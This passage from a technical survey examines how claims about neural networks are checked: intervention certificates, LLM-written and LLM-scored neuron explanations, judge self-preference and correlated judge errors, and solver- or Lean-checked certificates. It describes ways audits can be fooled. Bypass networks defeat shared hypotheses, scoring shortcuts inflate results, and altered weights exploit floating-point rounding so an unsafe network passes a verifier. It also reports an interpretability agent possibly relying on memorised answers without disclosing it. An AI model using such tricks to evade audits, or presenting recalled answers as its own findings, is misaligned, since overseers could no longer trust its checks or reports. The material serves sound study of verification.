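| | image edits | 1 | 37.6 of 757 | 1% |
| | image edits and setting the neuron | 0.5 | 13.7 of 490 | 1% |
| | image edits and setting the neuron | 1 | 35.0 of 2,258 | 1% |
| 3 with a bypass | image edits | 0.5 | 7.9 of 210 | 0% |
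| | image edits | 1 | 25.2 of 753 | 0% |
| | image edits and setting the neuron | 0.5 | 7.9 of 483 | 37% |
| | image edits and setting the neuron | 1 | 25.3 of 2,208 | 97% |

The certificates for image edits were correct because the candidates could still describe how the outputs depended on the images. The candidates failed only as claims about what happens inside the network. The 97% comes from three networks with ten images each, but the cause is clear enough that a larger sample would probably not change the conclusion.

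The shared error can also lead ISS to false results about other parts of the network. In one run of the red and green version, a large pointer selected a large right digit, so the output was 1. To test how the network classified the left digit, ISS switched the pointer's neuron to "small", which should have selected the left digit. It then tested the left digit's two unobserved combinations of size and colour. The switch had no effect, so the output still depended on the right digit and stayed at 1. ISS therefore incorrectly inferred that the network classifies the left digit as large if it is either large or red.

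Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025) describe the general problem in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*. A program that chooses its own data uses its assumed model both to select the data and to interpret them, so a wrong model can distort both steps. By the definition of circularity, the ISS check is circular for errors that all the candidates share, but not for errors on which they differ.

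Software engineers have run into the same problem when comparing programs. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) recounts an experiment in which 27 programmers independently implemented one specification. Their programs failed on the same inputs significantly more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Comparing outputs would not have revealed a mistake that all the programs made.

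The researchers built the bypasses deliberately, but networks can also acquire misleading internal variables in ordinary training. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained small transformers to close nested brackets. On the harder tasks, they could read the nesting depth from the internal state with a correlation of 0.67, but removing the directions that encoded it did not reduce accuracy. Blocking attention to the matching bracket reduced accuracy by about 97 percentage points. Other tests showed that the depth variable helped to direct attention. Still, if every candidate abstraction had made the answer depend directly on depth, all of them would have been wrong.

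*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) describes several models that predict from human-readable concepts but deliberately include a bypass that gives the predictor information from outside the concept units.

### How many random tests are enough

Khanzadeh and colleagues add a validation phase to detect an error that all the candidates share. This phase runs randomly chosen permitted interventions, whether or not the candidates disagree about them. A single wrong prediction shows that the truth was not among the candidates.

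Let $\rho$ be the share of permitted interventions that the survivors get wrong. As in the random tests for automata, the chance that $n$ independent interventions all miss the error is $(1-\rho)^n$, which is at most $e^{-\rho n}$. To keep this chance below $\beta$, it is enough to run

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(1/\beta)}{\rho}$$

interventions. For an error rate of 5% and a detection probability of 95%, this gives $\ln 20 / 0.05 \approx 59.9$, or 60 interventions. An error rate of 1% would take 300. Unlike the rule for automata, this one doesn't have to allow for a series of hypotheses, because validation tests only the final set of survivors.

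The researchers validated each certificate with 20 interventions, which detect a 5% error rate only 64% of the time. These interventions refuted 69% of the void certificates at the higher cost limit, which implies an error rate of about 6% if those certificates all had the same rate. Using 60 validation interventions would have been safer, but adding them to the roughly 25 that ISS itself used would have more than tripled the number of interventions for these networks.

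Choosing every intervention at random from the start refuted the candidates in 97% of runs on bypass networks. On networks with the assumed structure, however, ISS was about 48 times as efficient. ISS is efficient because it skips interventions on which the candidates agree, but only those interventions can reveal an error that all the candidates share.

A certificate that passes 60 random tests supports two claims. If the truth was among the candidates, the surviving candidates are right about every permitted intervention. Even if the truth wasn't among them, the auditor can be 95% confident that the survivors are wrong about fewer than 5% of permitted interventions. The second claim doesn't depend on the hypothesis class, but random testing would give the same guarantee for any abstraction that passed, however it was produced.

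Validation also can't reveal errors that appear only under interventions outside the permitted set. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) proves that two units in a network can have the same activations, and the same effects when removed one at a time, even though one is a backup that takes over when other units are removed and the other is irrelevant. Validation that changed only one unit at a time could not distinguish them.

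### Who chooses the candidates

In the coloured-digit study, people chose the hypothesis class. They specified which variables affect which, where each variable is in the network, and how the pointer's neuron selects a digit. ISS only had to determine how each neuron responds to its own digit.

These assumptions are also why the certificates need so few interventions. In the three-bit example at the start, 16 of the 256 possible functions fit the four recorded inputs. If ISS started with all 16, it would have to enumerate the unrecorded inputs, running all four, because some of the remaining functions would still give different outputs on any input it had not tried. In the red and green study, six interventions were enough to predict the results of 21, but only because the candidates were limited to abstractions in which each neuron responds to one digit. A broader hypothesis class is more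 likely to include the truth, but it leaves more disagreements to resolve.

Candidates with a bypass would have covered the three networks that failed, but researchers would have had to think of including them. Méloux and colleagues note that researchers have no systematic way to choose which algorithms to test. They list 56 formulas for XOR alone, with up to three levels of logic gates.

*Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) argues that listing candidate abstractions is impossible for systems that nobody fully understands, such as a network that predicts how proteins fold. Its method discovers abstractions without a list, but assumes a particular low-rank structure in the system's causal graph. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) groups inputs by how well a candidate predicts the effects of interventions on them, which can suggest improvements to the candidate. Outside a toy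 logic task, however, people still specify the task and the initial candidate.

Asking a language model for more varied candidates might help, but the candidates could still share an error. Rovai (2026), in *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent*, describes a satellite database whose two checking programs agreed on a count of 932 when the best later estimate was 220. Both programs relied on the same misreading of the source's status codes. Rovai then showed the faulty calculation to three language models and asked for independent checks. Of the 75 programs they wrote, 72 reproduced the error. This is only one case, but it suggests that asking for independent checks is not enough if the model starts from the same definitions.

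The networks in the ISS experiments were also much easier to audit than a language model. Each certificate covered edits to a single image, and hues came from a fixed grid to keep the number of interventions finite. Deciding whether any intervention within a cost limit separates two candidates is NP-complete, so the computation may become infeasible for larger problems. It was manageable in a version of the task with six digits and 4,096 candidates, where ISS needed about 12 interventions per image at the highest cost limit.

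Most importantly, the networks stored each variable in a neuron that the researchers had assigned to it. If a network spread each variable across several neurons, ISS would need an alignment map to intervene on the variables. If all the candidates used the same map, they would share any error in it, so their agreement would not show that the map was right.

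## Language models that write and score explanations of neural networks

An automaton or a causal model makes definite predictions, but an English sentence may not. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) write that natural language explanations "often need their own explanations". They point out that if a neuron is said to respond to "years between 2000 and 2003", "between" may or may not include 2000 and 2003, and the explanation may or may not cover "the year before 2002", which also names one of these years. Someone must decide which strings the sentence covers before it can serve as the specification for a proof.

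A person could make these decisions for one neuron, but not for hundreds of thousands. Researchers therefore usually have a language model, often the same one that wrote the explanation, work out what the explanation implies.

### Explain, simulate and score

OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* introduced the standard procedure in 2023. GPT-4 wrote and scored an explanation for each of 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, describe the steps:

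1. Run the target model on 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens each, and record how strongly each neuron activates on each token.
2. Show GPT-4 the five excerpts with a neuron's highest activations, and ask for a short description of what the neuron responds to.
3. Give the description to a simulator, also GPT-4, and ask it to predict the neuron's activation on each token of some unseen excerpts.
4. Score the description by the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

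GPT-4 described one neuron as responding to "days of the week". When Huang and colleagues tested the neuron, it activated in a sentence about a music class "every Wednesday evening" but not on "Thursday" in a sentence about grocery shopping. It also activated in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence that mentions no day of the week.

A description can have such faults and still score well, because the scoring set has only ten excerpts, five with the neuron's highest activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron activates on "Wednesday" but never on "Thursday", each of the five top excerpts contains one "Wednesday", and the random ones mention no day. A simulator that predicts equal activation on every day of the week gets a perfect score of 1. If one excerpt in 1,000 contains "Thursday", there is only a 0.5% chance that any of the five random ones does.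 Even if one of them contained it once, the score would still be 0.91.

OpenAI reported that over 1,000 neurons had explanations scoring at least 0.8, but acknowledged that the vast majority of explanations scored poorly. Huang and colleagues tested 300 of the neurons whose explanations scored at least 0.8. The neurons activated in 64% of the cases where their explanations implied they would, and the explanations covered only 50% of the cases in which the neurons activated. Among these 300 neurons, higher scores from GPT-4 were not associated with more accurate explanations.

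The score also depends on how researchers ask for the explanation. Lee and colleagues simplified the prompt, and GPT-3.5's average score on random neurons rose from 0.096 to 0.125. So a low score may reflect a weak explainer rather than a neuron with no simple description.

### Cheaper tests and agents

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers now often explain the features of a *sparse autoencoder* instead. This auxiliary network learns to rebuild the target model's internal state from a few active features out of many thousands. Predicting every token's activation for so many features takes a lot of compute. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) describes two tests that need less. In *detection*, a language model reads the explanation and picks out the excerpts that activate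 the feature. In *fuzzing*, some tokens in each excerpt are marked, and the model decides whether they fit the explanation.

Agents go further by choosing their own experiments. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes an agent that writes 12 prompts that should activate a feature and 12 similar ones that should not. It runs them through the target model, uses seven measures to score each hypothesis about what activates the feature, and revises the hypothesis to address its worst scores. The initial explanation of one feature was about knowledge of technology and troubleshooting, but the agent found that the feature responds to informal French in those contexts.

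After up to four rounds of revision, a revised hypothesis ranked first for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini as the agent's model, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. But four revisions competed against one original, so a revision would have ranked first 80% of the time if all five had been equally good and their scores had varied independently. The French example is better evidence for the method than these win rates. The agent can also test whether changing a feature alters the model's output, but by default it doesn't use the result to rank hypotheses.

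### High scores for random networks

Heap and colleagues tested whether explanation scores depend on anything the target model has learned. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of those models with random weights. Llama 3.1 70B wrote explanations of 100 features from each autoencoder and scored them, mainly by fuzzing.

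In many settings the random models scored about as well as the trained ones, especially at the larger sizes. Scores fell to near chance only in a control that gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared. Random networks had also passed the test for causal abstraction when the alignment map was powerful enough.

The explanations of the random models may have been true. A random network preserves much of the structure of its input, so one of its features may respond reliably to a single word. A description of such a feature is easy to confirm. In later layers, the trained models' features responded to a wider range of tokens, while the random models' features still responded to only one or a few. The explanations could therefore have high fidelity to the features without being adequate for someone who wants to know what the model learned.

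### Scoring explanations without reading them

In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) found that simple rules can beat language models at these tests without using the explanation or the text. Chen studied fuzzing results from Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts explanations of features. Each test has 20 excerpts that activate the feature and five that do not. In the activating excerpts, the program that builds the test marks only the tokens that activate the feature strongly. In each of the other five, it marks as many tokens as activate the feature at all, even weakly, in an average activating excerpt. These five therefore have more marks, 3.6 on average against 1.9, and counting the marks is usually enough to tell the two groups apart.

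Other tests have similar flaws. Neuronpedia's excerpts are usually centred on the token with the highest activation, so a rule can predict that the middle token activates the feature. OpenAI's files list the top five excerpts first, so a rule can predict high activation throughout those five.

| Test | What the rule uses | Rule's score | Language model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing, 500 features | number of marks, given the number in inactive excerpts | 0.969 | 0.838 |
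| Fuzzing, 500 other features | number of marks only | 0.902 | 0.844 |
| Simulation, Neuronpedia excerpts | position in the excerpt | 0.720 | 0.386 |
| Simulation, 400 of OpenAI's neurons | order of the excerpts | 0.227 | 0.160 |

Each fuzzing score averages the accuracy on active and inactive excerpts, so guessing gives 0.5. The simulation scores are correlations, so guessing gives about 0. Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen had to reconstruct them.

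These results do not show that the language models used the same shortcuts. GPT-4 never saw the order of OpenAI's excerpts. When Chen gave the inactive excerpts the same pattern of marks as the active ones, the accuracy of the counting rule fell to chance, but that of Llama 3.1 70B barely changed. There is some evidence that Gemini 2.0 Flash relied on position, because it accepted active excerpts 24 percentage points less often when the middle token had no mark.

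Chen then cut new excerpts at random positions and compared scores using each feature's own explanation with scores using another feature's. A commercial model called Jev, which chooses among fixed answers instead of writing text, scored 0.331 with the right explanation and 0.013 with the wrong one. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.194 and 0.019. The scores with the right explanation are much better evidence than the 0.838 on the original test, because they depend on having the right explanation. Chen proposes counting a score as evidence only if it beats every rule that ignores the explanation and the score with a wrong explanation does not.

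Researchers often use these scores to compare explanation methods, and Chen did not find that the shortcuts change how the methods rank. But that result is weak, because in all 200 trials the statistical test missed a shortcut that Chen had planted.

### Agents that may already know the answer

Another way to test an agent is to check whether it reaches the same conclusions as human researchers. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues tried this on six published circuit analyses in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026). They gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 the components of each circuit and had it work out what each component does. The agent could patch components, inspect what attention heads attend to, and write new prompts. GPT-5 then judged which of the published descriptions each of the agent's explanations matched.

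The agent made 6,382 tool calls, about 14 for each component it analysed, and its explanations often matched the published ones. But Claude did about as well when it received a fixed set of experimental results and had to answer in one step. The evaluation compared only final answers, so the agent got no credit for designing its own experiments.

One of the six tasks was the name task in GPT-2 small. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about this circuit directly, without any experiments, it listed attention heads by layer and number and gave their published roles. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of having memorised the circuit, so it could have recognised a remembered answer as correct. Claude's memorisation would have been easy to miss because Claude had not mentioned during the analysis that it recognised the task, most of its explanations avoided the published terms, and its answers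 were imperfect.

To find out how much Claude relied on memory, the researchers mixed the experimental results with randomly shuffled ones. Accuracy dropped substantially once shuffled results made up more than 70% of the mixture, so Claude was not only reciting the published answer. Below that level, accuracy hardly changed, which could mean either that Claude was using its memory or that it could still detect the pattern despite the noise.

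The published answers were not always reliable either. An earlier study described one head in Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token, but the agent's experiments did not consistently show this. Haklay and colleagues checked 150 texts and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. An agent that reported this accurately could receive a lower score for disagreeing with the reference.

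They therefore propose a test that needs neither a published answer nor a judge. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output. The test scores the agent's groups from −1 to 1 on whether their heads are interchangeable in this way. Across five tasks, groups chosen by human experts scored between 0.02 and 0.21, the agent's groups averaged between −0.13 and 0.07, and random groups scored −0.18 or less. But the test doesn't use the descriptions, so a correct group would get the same score whether its description was true or false.

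### A model's account of itself

A model trained to explain its own computations might do so more accurately than other models trained to explain the same computations. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) call this advantage *privileged access* in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*.

In their main experiment, the target was Llama 3.1 8B. They inserted a feature of its internal state into an explainer as if it were a word, and trained the explainer to produce the feature's description from Neuronpedia. They then tested the explainers on new features and on complete internal states, which were not used in training. The table below shows two kinds of score, both out of 100. A language model judged how well each description matched the reference, and a simulator measured how well the explanations of complete states predicted activations.

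| Explainer | Match with reference description | Score on complete states |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (the target) | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |

The target did much better than Qwen, and on complete states it also beat a Llama model almost nine times its size. But Llama 3 8B, an earlier model in the same family, did just as well as the target. The advantage therefore seems to come from having similar internal states and doesn't require the explainer to be the same model. Li and colleagues also interpret it this way. The "self-explainer" was itself a fine-tuned copy of the target, describing the original.

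The reference descriptions came from existing automated methods, so an explainer can learn their mistakes. Li and colleagues report that their explainers sometimes beat the reference descriptions on the simulator's score, and attribute this to noise in the references. That is plausible, but they had trained the simulator on descriptions from Neuronpedia, so it could share some of the same errors.

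Two other experiments avoid this problem because their labels were measured outcomes. In one, the explainer predicted how the target's answer would change if the researchers replaced part of the target's internal state. In the other, it predicted the effect of removing a hint such as "Hint: B" from a multiple-choice question. The figures below give the share of predictions that were exactly right when the target was Qwen3 8B.

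| Explainer | Replacing an internal state | Removing a hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3 8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

These results are good evidence that training can make a model's account of itself more accurate, and that similarity to the target helps. Models did poorly without this training, which is a reason not to trust the accounts they give without it. Even after training, Qwen was wrong about the effect of a hint in about one case in six. The experiments provide no evidence that a model would correctly report something that existing methods cannot measure, because Li and colleagues needed those methods to produce the labels and check the answers. They recommend validating such self-descriptions with more rigorous techniques when the stakes are high.

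### Judges that favour their own answers

When one model both writes and judges an explanation, it may be too lenient. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) measured this bias in answers to 620 medical questions from practising doctors. Eight models answered every question, and each then ranked all eight answers without being told which model wrote which. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven did. All eight models favoured their own answers, including those whose answers ranked among the worst.

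A model that seems to prefer its own answers may instead be unsure which answer is right. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) argue that judges are often unsure about questions they cannot answer themselves, and may choose a wrong answer whoever wrote it. When they replaced the judge's own wrong answers with wrong answers from other models, about half of the earlier findings of self-preference lost statistical significance. This makes the bias look smaller, but a model used as both explainer and scorer would still be least reliable at scoring the cases it explains wrongly.

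Self-preference does not appear in every setting. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested judges that worked from written accounts of a model's internal states. A judge with the same weights as the writer never gained more from the accounts than a judge from another model family did. On one task, it gained 51.5% over a baseline with shuffled evidence, while the other judge gained 73.3%. However, the other judge was probably more capable, which could have hidden a small bias.

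### What a second opinion is worth

Using a different model as the scorer prevents a model from favoring its own explanations, but the two models may still make the same mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses in 400 cases with known answers. The models were right 92% of the time on average, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56.

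Suppose two judges each make a wrong yes-or-no decision with probability $p$, and their errors have a correlation of $\rho$. The probability that both are wrong is

$$p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p).$$

The first term is the probability for independent judges, and the second is the increase due to shared errors. With $p = 0.08$ and $\rho = 0.56$, this gives $0.0064 + 0.0412 \approx 0.048$.

| | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.56 |
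|---|---|---|
| Both judges are wrong | 0.64% | 4.8% |
| The second is wrong when the first is wrong | 8% | 60% |
| The verdict is wrong when they agree | 0.75% | 5.1% |

The second judge catches only 40% of the first one's errors, compared with the 92% an independent judge would catch. Agreement between the two lowers the chance of error from 8% to 5.1%, whereas agreement between independent judges would lower it to 0.75%. The calculation implies that both judges are wrong at the same time about 7.4 times as often as independent judges would be, close to the 7.7 times that Hossain and colleagues measured.

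They express the loss as an effective number of judges,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho},$$

which is 1.28 for these two. Adding more judges helps little if they are equally correlated, because the number can never exceed $1/\rho$, or about 1.8. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) found that nine models from seven families were worth only 2.18 independent judges on a language task. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model 71.8%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong in 9% of cases.

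Choosing a judge from another company does not make its errors independent. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies, and 0.40 between models in Google's Gemini family. The correlation between leading models and smaller open ones was only 0.07. Adding five smaller models to a panel of six leading ones raised its majority-vote accuracy on the 400 cases from 90.0% to 91.5%. But the smaller models were much less accurate individually, and a panel of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 reached 93.3%. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites related evidence that judges favour other models that behave like them.

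None of these studies measured correlations between errors in explaining neurons, and those correlations could be higher or lower. An auditor would have to measure them on features whose function is already known.

### Letting the target model decide

Shared errors matter most when one language model approves another's explanation just by reading it. Simulation is less vulnerable because it compares predictions with the target model's actual activations. Suppose an explainer wrongly reports that a neuron responds to every day of the week, and the simulator makes the same error. The simulator predicts an activation on "Thursday", the neuron stays inactive, and the score falls even though the two language models agree. Testing predictions on unseen inputs therefore partly removes the circularity.

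It works only if "Thursday" appears in the test. An agent that writes its own test prompts may leave out the cases it overlooked when forming its hypothesis. Huang and colleagues reduced this risk by searching a large body of text for anything that activated the neuron, whether or not it fitted the explanation. Such a search can find a sentence about Philadelphia, which a model writing tests for a days-of-the-week explanation would be unlikely to produce. They still used GPT-3.5 to decide which strings fitted the explanation, but checked its work by hand and found over 95% of the test sentences valid.

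Predicting a neuron's activations also doesn't show whether the neuron affects the model's output. Testing that requires an intervention. For neurons that supposedly represent years, Huang and colleagues took prompts such as "The year after 2023 is", replaced the neuron's activation with its value from another prompt, and checked whether the answer changed as the explanation implied. Across the explanations they tested this way, they found no evidence that the neurons played the causal role described. A neuron may respond to years while the model relies on many other neurons to produce the answer, so the explanation could be right about when the neuron activates and still be useless for controlling the model.

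Both kinds of test still require interpreting the sentence. A simulator might read a vague description as the explainer intended, while a human auditor reads it differently. The score then applies to the simulator's reading. The simulator's predictions, however, are precise, and anyone with access to the target model can check them without trusting either language model.

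## Certificates written by a machine and checked by a separate program

An English explanation needs a reader to interpret it, but language models can also write formulas and proofs that an ordinary program can check. The model can then be large, opaque and unreliable, as long as the checking program is correct.

### Learners and certifiers

Engineers were dividing the work this way before language models could write useful proofs. Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe (2023), in *Neural Abstractions*, simplify physical systems, such as a jet engine, whose state $x$ changes at a rate $f(x)$. A learner trains a small neural network $N$ to imitate $f$ on a sample of states. In the simplest case, with no outside disturbances, a certifier then tries to prove that

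$$\|f(x) - N(x)\| \le \varepsilon$$

for every state in a chosen region. The certifier is an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions has a solution. If it finds a state where the error exceeds $\varepsilon$, the learner adds that state and others nearby to its sample and tries again.

If the solver proves that no such state exists, every path of the real system is also a possible path of the abstraction, which consists of $N$ plus an arbitrary disturbance of up to $\varepsilon$. So if the abstraction cannot reach a dangerous state, neither can the real system. The loop resembles L*, but here the solver can answer the equivalence query because $f$ is an explicit formula with few variables. The check is not circular, because the solver also covers states that the learner never sampled.

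Abate and colleagues verified six benchmark systems, four of which an established tool could not handle. The networks were tiny, with at most 28 hidden neurons, and certification was the slowest step. *On the Trade-off Between Efficiency and Precision of Neural Abstraction* (Edwards, Giacobbe and Abate, 2023) extends the method to systems with more variables and discusses using it on systems whose rate of change is itself given by a complex neural network.

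### A language model proposes a certificate

In *LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026), the proposer is OpenAI's language model GPT-5.6. One problem in the paper has two state variables, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and a controller that can push each with a strength of up to 1. The system starts within 0.6 of the origin and must never come within 1 of the point (2, 2).

GPT-5.6 proposed a controller that pushes each variable by $-x_i/(1+x_i^2)$, along with a *barrier function*,

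$$B(x) = 1 - x_1^2 - x_2^2.$$

This function is positive inside a circle of radius 1 and negative outside it. If the system starts inside the circle and moves inwards whenever it reaches the edge, it can never get out to the unsafe region. That gives four conditions to check:

| Condition | Why it holds | Checker |
|---|---|---|
| The controller never pushes harder than 1 | Its strongest push is 0.5 | cvc5, a solver |
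| $B \ge 0$ at every starting state | $B$ is at least 0.64 there | Z3, a solver |
| $B < 0$ at every unsafe state | They are all at least 1.82 from the origin | Z3 |
| $B$ increases wherever $B = 0$ | It increases at a rate of at least 0.3 | Lean |

The last condition contains a cosine and covers an unbounded region. Only cvc5 could accept the query, and it timed out after 30 seconds. The program then switched to Lean, a proof assistant in which a small program called the kernel checks every step of a proof.

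GPT-5.6 wrote the proof. It rewrites the rate at which $B$ changes as

$$\sum_{i=1}^{2}\frac{2x_i^2}{1+x_i^2} \;-\; \frac{(7-x_1^2)\,x_1x_2}{5} \;+\; \frac{2x_2^2\,(1+\cos x_1)}{5}.$$

On the circle, $x_1^2 + x_2^2 = 1$, so the sum is at least 1. The middle term lowers the total by at most 0.7 and the last term is never negative, so the total is at least 0.3. Lean rejected two earlier attempts, one for an unknown theorem name and one for using a theorem incorrectly. Its error messages helped GPT-5.6 correct them. GPT-5.6 could not make the task easier by changing the statement, because the program had fixed it in advance. The program also rejects proofs that contain placeholders or extra axioms.

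Cao and colleagues separately proved in Lean that any system is safe if it and its barrier function meet the four conditions. The theorem assumes that the system's equations determine a unique path for all future time.

### How often it works, and what the result rests on

Cao and colleagues tested the method on 105 problems about safety and stability, and it produced verified certificates for 81 of them (77%). GPT-5.6's first proposals, made without feedback, accounted for 63 of these. The total was 57 when solvers were the only checkers and 60 when Lean was the only checker. The method had a lower success rate on the 25 problems that the researchers had added to make the benchmark harder, solving 15 (60%). It returns no certificate when it fails, so these failures reduce its coverage but don't affect its soundness.

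Earlier tools could handle 51 of the problems and certified 19 by their own standards. Only 11 of those certificates passed when the researchers required the exact conditions. Some of the tools had allowed a small numerical tolerance or left out a neighbourhood of the origin. A certificate can therefore prove a slightly different claim from the one its user has in mind. The new method certified 40 of the 51 under the exact conditions.

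Its own certificates still depend heavily on the solvers. The 81 certificates involved 296 conditions, and for 253 of them the only evidence is a solver's result that no counterexample exists. Lean proofs cover the other 43. Fifty-two of the certificates rely entirely on solvers. Sending every condition to Lean instead reduced the amount of software that had to be trusted, but Lean completed only 64 of the 81 certificates and took nearly ten minutes on average for each. The solvers took about four seconds for each certificate they could complete.

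### Language models that write part of a verifier

Language models can also write rules that a verifier uses. An *abstract interpreter* analyses a program or neural network on a range of inputs at once. For each operation in the network, it needs a rule that turns limits on the operation's input into limits on its output. The rule is sound if the output limits always contain every value the operation could produce. One unsound rule could lead to false certificates for any network that uses the operation, so experts have usually written these rules by hand.

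In *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters*, Gu, Singh and Singh (2025) had language models write the rules for abstract interpreters. A program checks each proposed rule for errors of form, and a second language model repairs any it finds. A verifier built on Z3 then tries to prove that the rule is sound for every possible range of inputs. If the proof fails, the next prompt includes counterexamples and a cost that measures how far the true outputs fall outside the proposed limits.

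One of the operations was HardSigmoid, which is 0 below −3, 1 above 3, and a straight line in between. For input ranges that extend beyond both −3 and 3, Llama 4 Maverick first proposed the same line as both the upper and lower limit. For the range −4 to 4, that line is $x/8 + 1/2$. At $x = 3$ the function equals 1 but the line gives 0.875, so the upper limit is too low. For this range, a sound rule could use $(x+4)/7$ as the upper limit and $(x+3)/7$ as the lower limit.

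Llama needed several rounds of feedback to find a sound rule for HardSigmoid, while GPT-5 found one without counterexamples. For operations that already had expert-written rules, GPT-5's rules let the verifier certify the same share of images as the experts' rules did. For HardSigmoid, which had no earlier sound rule of this kind, the share ranged from 13% to 100% depending on the network. Gu and colleagues prove that the search finishes if every step lowers the score it is minimizing by a fixed amount, but nothing guarantees that a language model will find such a step.

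Z3 could not handle three of the operations, including one called GeLU, so the researchers checked those rules by hand. They write that GeLU always increases, so the rule they describe uses its values at the two ends of the input range as limits. But GeLU is about −0.004 at −3 and falls to about −0.17 at −0.75. For inputs between −3 and 1, the limits would be −0.004 and 0.84, which do not contain −0.17. If the generated code follows the description, the rule is unsound, and certificates that depend on these limits are void.

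### A correct proof of the wrong rule

A checker compares an object with a specification, so it can find mistakes in the object but not in the specification. In *Spec2Weights*, Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) had language models write the weights of small neural networks from plain-language descriptions of rules, without any training. The researchers then tried to prove that each network follows its rule exactly. The rule is the abstraction in this case, and the network was written to match it.

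These proofs are good at catching the language model's mistakes. One network was meant to give the day of the week for any date from 1600 to 2399. The language model had used 4 instead of 5 for a constant, and the check showed that the network's answer was off by one day for every date. The researchers also altered single weights in working networks. The certificates caught all 567 alterations that made a network inexact, while tests on 20,000 random inputs missed 42 of them. Claude Opus 5.5's first submissions were provably exact for 25 of 30 new specifications. The other five computed taxes and were within 11 cents of the right amount at every whole dollar tested.

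Another network computes US income tax under the 2024 rate schedule, and its certificate guarantees an error of at most $1.90 for incomes up to $2 million. Tax brackets change from year to year, so someone who used the network for 2026 income could get the wrong amount even though the certificate was still correct about the 2024 schedule. Further checks against that schedule would not reveal the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn that an outdated tax schedule "is certified just as readily".

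The domain can mislead users in the same way. A network for finding shortest paths is exact only for distances up to 4,096 and returns 4,096 for anything longer. It had passed every test on graphs with up to 200 nodes. The certificate gives the limit, but someone still has to make sure users stay within it.

### When the checker is wrong

A checker can also accept false claims, because most neural network verifiers treat a network as if it calculated with exact real numbers. But computers round after almost every operation, and adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result.

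Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used rounding errors to refute proofs by MIPVerify, a verifier meant to either prove that no small change to an image alters the network's answer or find such a change. They dimmed an image until MIPVerify could only just prove the answer safe. Then they took the image within the allowed range of changes that came closest to altering the answer, and made tiny random adjustments to it. Rounding errors caused the network to classify some of the adjusted images differently, although MIPVerify had ruled this out.

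The network's rounding errors also depended on which software and hardware ran it, so one file of weights can define several slightly different functions. Verifiers can also make mistakes without an attacker. Jia and Rinard cite earlier reports that MIPVerify and another verifier, Reluplex, occasionally gave wrong results on large benchmarks.

Formally verifying the checker does not by itself solve this problem. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) studied a certifier that calculates with exact fractions and that other researchers had proved correct. It certifies an image if the network's highest-scoring class leads every other class by more than $L\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the largest permitted change to the image and $L$ limits how fast the lead can shrink. For three normally trained networks, Murray found false certificates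 only for changes of about 2 in a million or less, which are too small to matter in practice.

Murray then altered the weights of a network that recognises handwritten digits. The altered network adds a million to every neuron in its last hidden layer and cancels the effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic this makes almost no difference, but in 32-bit arithmetic numbers near a million are 0.0625 apart, so 1,000,000.03 rounds to 1,000,000.

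| | Original network | Altered network |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 98.40% | 98.33% |
| Certified test images with a counterexample | none found | 24 of 9,549 |

Similar changes to two other networks gave 204 and 370 false certificates. The search could have missed some, so the true numbers may be higher. The certifier's proof was correct, but it assumed exact arithmetic, so these certificates were invalid. Someone who wanted an unsafe network to pass an audit could exploit this.

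### Proofs that someone else can check

One remedy is for a verifier to output a proof along with its verdict. Many verifiers split a question about a ReLU network into cases, each of which is a list of linear inequalities, and try to show that no case has a solution. Suppose a counterexample in one case would have to satisfy

$$x + y \le 3, \qquad x - y \le 1, \qquad x > 2.$$

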